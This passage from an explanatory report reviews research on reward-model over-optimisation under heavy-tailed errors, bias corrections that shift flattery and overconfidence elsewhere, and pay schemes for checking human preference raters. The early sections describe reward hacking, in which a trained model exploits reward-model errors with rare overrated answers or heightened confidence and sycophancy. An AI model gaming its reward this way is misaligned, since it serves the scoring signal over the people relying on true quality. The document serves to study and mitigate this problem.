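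| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 33 to 1 | 13,000 to 1 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.1 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 if good and 2 if bad | 2 to 1 | 1 to 6 | Almost certainly bad |

Normal errors become rare so quickly as they get larger that a bad output hardly ever scores 10. The t distribution has heavy tails, so very large errors are much more common. A score of 10 then almost certainly involves a huge error, which is nearly as likely for a bad output as for a good one. In the last row, the errors are normal but larger for bad outputs, so the highest scores come from bad outputs.

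Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a penalty for moving away from the starting point may not solve this problem if the errors are heavy-tailed. A model could answer as before except in one case in a thousand, when it gives an answer that the reward model overrates by 10,000. This adds 10 to the average reward and nothing to quality. In a heavy-tailed distribution such answers are not extremely rare to begin with, so the penalty for making them slightly more common is small. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can instead raise quality without limit.

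Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. This is only partly reassuring, because they think the errors are not independent of quality in practice.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests these ideas on picking the highest-scoring of N outputs. It proves that, when quality is bounded, the winner's true quality approaches the maximum as N grows under normal errors and levels off under Laplace errors. Under heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average quality of a random output. In simulations where the worst outputs had the largest errors, picking the highest-scoring of 512 outputs could give a worse result than picking at random.

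Such failures were rare with real reward models. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and found failures only in code generation. In a separate test on maths problems with up to 256 answers, they found no clear decline when the reward models saw both the question and the answer. When one of the reward models saw only the answers, accuracy on the harder set of problems peaked at 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

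*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, picking the best of N samples avoids the severe failure that Kwa and colleagues found possible under a penalty. These results do not show that reinforcement learning is equally safe.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much further more data lets a developer go. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, their theory puts the achievable gain in true score at roughly a constant times

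√min(log M, K).

Optimising beyond K = log M therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. The returns to data also diminish quickly. On this curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons adds as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The pattern persisted when random noise changed 33.6 per cent of the labels. But this noise followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the result is weak evidence about raters who share a preference for length or flattery.

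### Better raters, more ratings and corrected rewards

Developers can average several people's ratings to remove private errors, and use the same raters for every answer to a prompt to remove differences in severity. Running one automated judge repeatedly helps less. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, repetition made the scores more consistent, but they were still less accurate than a second trained human's on three of four essay sets from one collection and on essays from a Brazilian exam.

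Choosing different raters and instructions may reduce the shared biases, as the small gaps in Community Alignment suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and checking whether the data reward agreement with false claims before training on them. But *compar:IA* (2026), on a French government site that collects votes on chatbot answers, argues that many effects of style are hard to eliminate when collecting votes because they reflect how people judge and are not slips.

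Wen and colleagues call for more research on helping people judge outputs that are hard to check. Language models could help, but they may be least useful where people struggle most. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a language model giving yes/no judgements matched the human verdict 93 per cent of the time when all five annotators agreed, and performance was closely tied to how much they agreed.

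When a model replaces human raters, its instructions can also bias the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as empathy and supportiveness, likely to make an automated judge favour flattery. They trained a small Llama model with judges told either to emphasise or to play down these values. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with playing them down.

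Another approach is to correct the reward for a known bias, for example by subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this with another small Llama model. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Training without the penalty had changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. The reward model still gave higher scores for other features, and because length no longer raised the reward, training reinforced those features more strongly.

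Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction removed one bias without creating or worsening another. Most tests use a fixed set of outputs, but the corrected reward changes which outputs the model produces. They recommend testing a correction on the outputs the model produces under optimisation, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

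## Can paying raters by a different schedule make their ratings more reliable?

Rating answers carefully takes effort, and a company that buys ratings cannot see how much effort each rater makes. This makes the company a principal and the rater its agent. In theory, pay that rises linearly with a rater's results on a set of checks is closer to the ideal contract than a bonus for passing. But having an informative check can matter more than which of these schedules the company chooses, and neither schedule removes a bias that the raters share with the check.

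### Checking for carelessness

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who compares pairs of answers. The rater chooses the probability η with which they consider a pair carefully and report their own preference. Otherwise they pick at random. The company cannot see η, and it cannot call any single label wrong, because two careful people may prefer different answers.

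The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count the matches. Suppose 70 per cent of careful raters would prefer answer A, and the expert also has a 70 per cent chance of preferring it. A careful label then matches the expert's 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a random one. More generally, the rater matches the expert with probability

(1 + cη)/2,

where c measures how informative the check is. Here c is only 0.16. If both probabilities were 95 per cent, c would be 0.81.

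Liu, Wang and colleagues used four preference datasets to estimate how many pairs an expert would have to check to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one. On three of them, even the best possible test needed about 100 to 500 pairs. A company that can pay experts to check that many pairs could hire them to do the rating instead. The fourth dataset contained mostly clear choices and needed far fewer checks.

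Their alternative is to show the rater some pairs twice and check whether the labels match. Random labels match half the time, and careful labels match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for changes of mind. The formula above still holds, with c = 1 − δ. In their main simulations δ is 0.02, so a fully careful rater repeats 99 per cent of their choices, and a rater who is careful 80 per cent of the time repeats 89 per cent.

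Real raters may be much less consistent. In the experiment from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* described earlier, people repeated only 68 per cent of their choices, which means cη = 0.36 in the formula. If those people were always careful, c was 0.36, well below 0.80, the lowest value that Liu, Wang and colleagues tried when they varied δ. If they were sometimes careless, c was higher.

### A bonus or a payment for each match

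The company can pay a base wage and add a bonus if the number of matches reaches a pass mark. Or it can use a linear schedule, which adds an amount proportional to the share of matches.

If the rater is risk-neutral, the linear payment achieves the ideal result with a single check. The share of matches, M, gives an unbiased measure of care, (2M − 1)/c, whose mean is η. The random errors cancel for the same reason as in the regulator's menu of tangents.

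But the company has to know c. Suppose care costs the rater 0.18η² and the company wants η = 0.9. At η = 0.9, an extra unit of care costs 0.324 and raises the share of matches by c/2, so the payment must rise by 0.648/c for each unit of M. This rate is 0.66 if c is 0.98, but 4.05 if c is 0.16. If the company assumes c is 0.98 when it is really 0.36, a rater who accepts the contract chooses η = 0.33.

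This contract also needs a low base wage. With c = 0.98 and a rater who has no better use for the time, the base is −0.48, so a rater who picked at random would owe money on average. If the company cannot charge raters and raises the base to zero, its expected payment rises from 0.15 to 0.62. Liu, Wang and colleagues allowed negative base wages in their simulations.

A risk-averse rater also wants compensation for the chance of being unlucky in the checks. More checks reduce this risk, so the company's payoff approaches what it could earn if it observed care directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues proved that with n checks, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear pay and 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Going from 100 to 10,000 checks divides the gap by 100 under linear pay but only by about 14 under a bonus. No schedule can shrink the gap faster than 1/n.

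Earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii favoured bonuses. In their model, the agent chooses from a few distinct levels of effort, and the gap under a bonus shrinks exponentially. But a rater can always be slightly less careful, and small reductions in care are hard to detect.

These rates also assume that the results of different checks are independent. A rater who is tired on the day of the checks may fail many of them. If the results of any two checks have a correlation of 0.05, even an unlimited number of checks would measure care no more precisely than 20 independent ones.

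### How raters respond to a pass mark

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the result on bonuses to a broader class of tests. One example, in which each check measures quality with a normally distributed error, shows why the bonus converges slowly.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the rater earns a bonus of 1 if their average score is at least 1. The effort of producing quality θ reduces the rater's payoff by 0.2θ². With 100 checks, a risk-neutral rater does best by aiming for a quality of 1.21 and fails 2 per cent of the time. With 10,000 checks, a rater who stayed at 1.21 would almost never fail, so they can save effort by moving closer to the pass mark. The best quality for the rater is now 1.03, with a failure rate of 0.12 per cent. Linear pay gives the rater no such reason to reduce quality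 as the number of checks grows.

Linear pay converges faster, but Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that it gives the company less clear control over what the rater does. With enough checks, a rater who wants the bonus must end up close to the pass mark, while linear pay offers no similar guarantee.

The difference matters when the company does not know how much effort careful rating takes. Suppose a given quality takes twice as much effort as the company thought. With 100 checks, the rater on the bonus scheme lowers quality only from 1.21 to 1.17. A linear payment that would also have produced 1.21 now produces 0.60. But if the same quality takes five times as much effort, the bonus no longer covers the effort of passing and the rater gives up, while linear pay still produces a quality of 0.24.

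When the company does know the rater's costs, linear pay doesn't have this weakness. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, the rater's care approaches the ideal level under both schedules, and their bound on the remaining gap shrinks faster under linear pay.

### How much the schedule matters

In one of their simulations, with a risk-averse rater and δ = 0.02, the ideal level of care was 0.94. The company's loss under linear pay, compared with the ideal contract, settled at about 0.0123/n, where n is the number of checks. The ideal contract is worth about 0.30 to the company, so with 100 checks the loss is about 0.04 per cent of its value. A calculation for the same case puts the loss under the best bonus at about 0.3 per cent. Linear pay is better, but a company might reasonably prefer the bonus because it is simpler.

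The loss is much larger when the checks are less informative. With c = 0.36, the value suggested by the experiment on repeated choices, linear pay with 100 checks loses about 2 per cent. With c = 0.16, as in the expert example, it loses about 10 per cent.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also ran simulations based on the four datasets. Repeated questions generally did better than expert checks, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many choices were close to even. The simulations involved no paid raters, and the preference probabilities came from reward models, human scores and GPT-4 ratings. The advantage of repeated questions depends on how consistent real raters are.

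### A trial with test questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person read nine pairs of answers and judged which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs were tests with a known correct choice, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the base payment.

For 45 people, the two test questions contained a sentence telling them which answer to select. The other 45 saw the same two pairs without this sentence, so the questions looked ordinary. The table shows average accuracy on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

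| Test questions | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |
| Without an instruction | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones slightly better, but this could easily be chance. If a rater answers seven questions and has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, their accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points from luck alone.

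The trial also offered everyone the same bonus, so it does not show whether the bonus made anyone more careful or how it compares with linear pay. It shows only that passing the test was associated with better ratings. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Christopher Harris in which rewards tied to test questions improved workers' accuracy.

### When raters can recognise the checks

Suppose a rater labels 100 pairs and recognises the 10 test questions among them. They can answer those carefully, pick at random on the other 90, and still get a perfect test score and full pay under either schedule.

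Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred test questions that look like the rest. Small sets are easier to attack, and Liu, Cai and colleagues cite work by Checco, Bates and Demartini on how raters can collude to identify the test questions. The questions also need clear answers, because otherwise a careful rater with an unusual preference could fail. But if most of the ordinary pairs are close calls, a very easy pair stands out. Repeated pairs do not need a known answer, although a rater who remembers the first choice can repeat it without thinking.

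Raters may also work from labels that an AI has drafted. Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying for accuracy then becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose the AI mislabels a share p of items, and a rater can catch a share e of its errors at a cost of e²/2 per item. If the company pays R for each correct label, the rater chooses e = Rp. To get raters to catch half the errors, the company must pay 5 per correct label when p is 10 per cent and 50 when p is 1 per cent. It pays this for nearly every item, because most of the AI's labels are already correct.

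Yin and colleagues proved that no payment that rises with accuracy, linear or not, avoids this problem. Their proof covers ordinary test questions and agreement between raters, and it assumes that payments cannot be negative. A company that could charge risk-neutral raters a fee in advance could recover the extra cost.

Their solution is to plant errors in some of the AI's labels and pay raters a bonus for correcting them. If 5 per cent of items contain a planted error and each correction earns 10, a rater gains 0.5 per unit of e and chooses e = 0.5. The expected bonus is 0.25 per item, however accurate the AI is. But this too works only if the planted errors look like the AI's own mistakes, so the company can reuse real mistakes that earlier raters corrected, if it has enough of them.

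### Paying for a shared bias

All of these schedules reward agreement with something, such as an expert, a known answer or the rater's own earlier choice. Suppose that in some pairs the shorter answer is better, but the expert shares the raters' bias, so that the expert and most of the careful raters each have an 80 per cent chance of choosing the longer one. By the formula for expert checks, these raters match the expert 68 per cent of the time. A rater who picks at random matches 50 per cent of the time, and one who correctly chooses the shorter answer 80 per cent of the time matches only 32 per cent. The most accurate rater therefore earns the least on these pairs, and a higher payment per match gives that rater a stronger reason to copy the expert's bias.

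Test questions can have the same problem. Liu, Cai and colleagues choose the pairs about which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's preferences matched the existing labels for more than 90 per cent of the most certain tenth of pairs. This makes the answers predictable, but some will be wrong if the reward model and the people who supplied the labels both favour longer responses. They suggest having experts review the questions, which helps only if the experts do not share the bias.

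Checking raters against their own earlier choices removes the expert's influence, but a rater who always picks the longer answer, without reading either, repeats every choice and earns the maximum. Liu, Wang and colleagues rule this out in their model by assuming that careless raters choose at random. Swapping the order of the answers would catch someone who always picks the first one, but to catch someone who always picks the longer one, the company needs pairs in which it already knows that the shorter answer is better.
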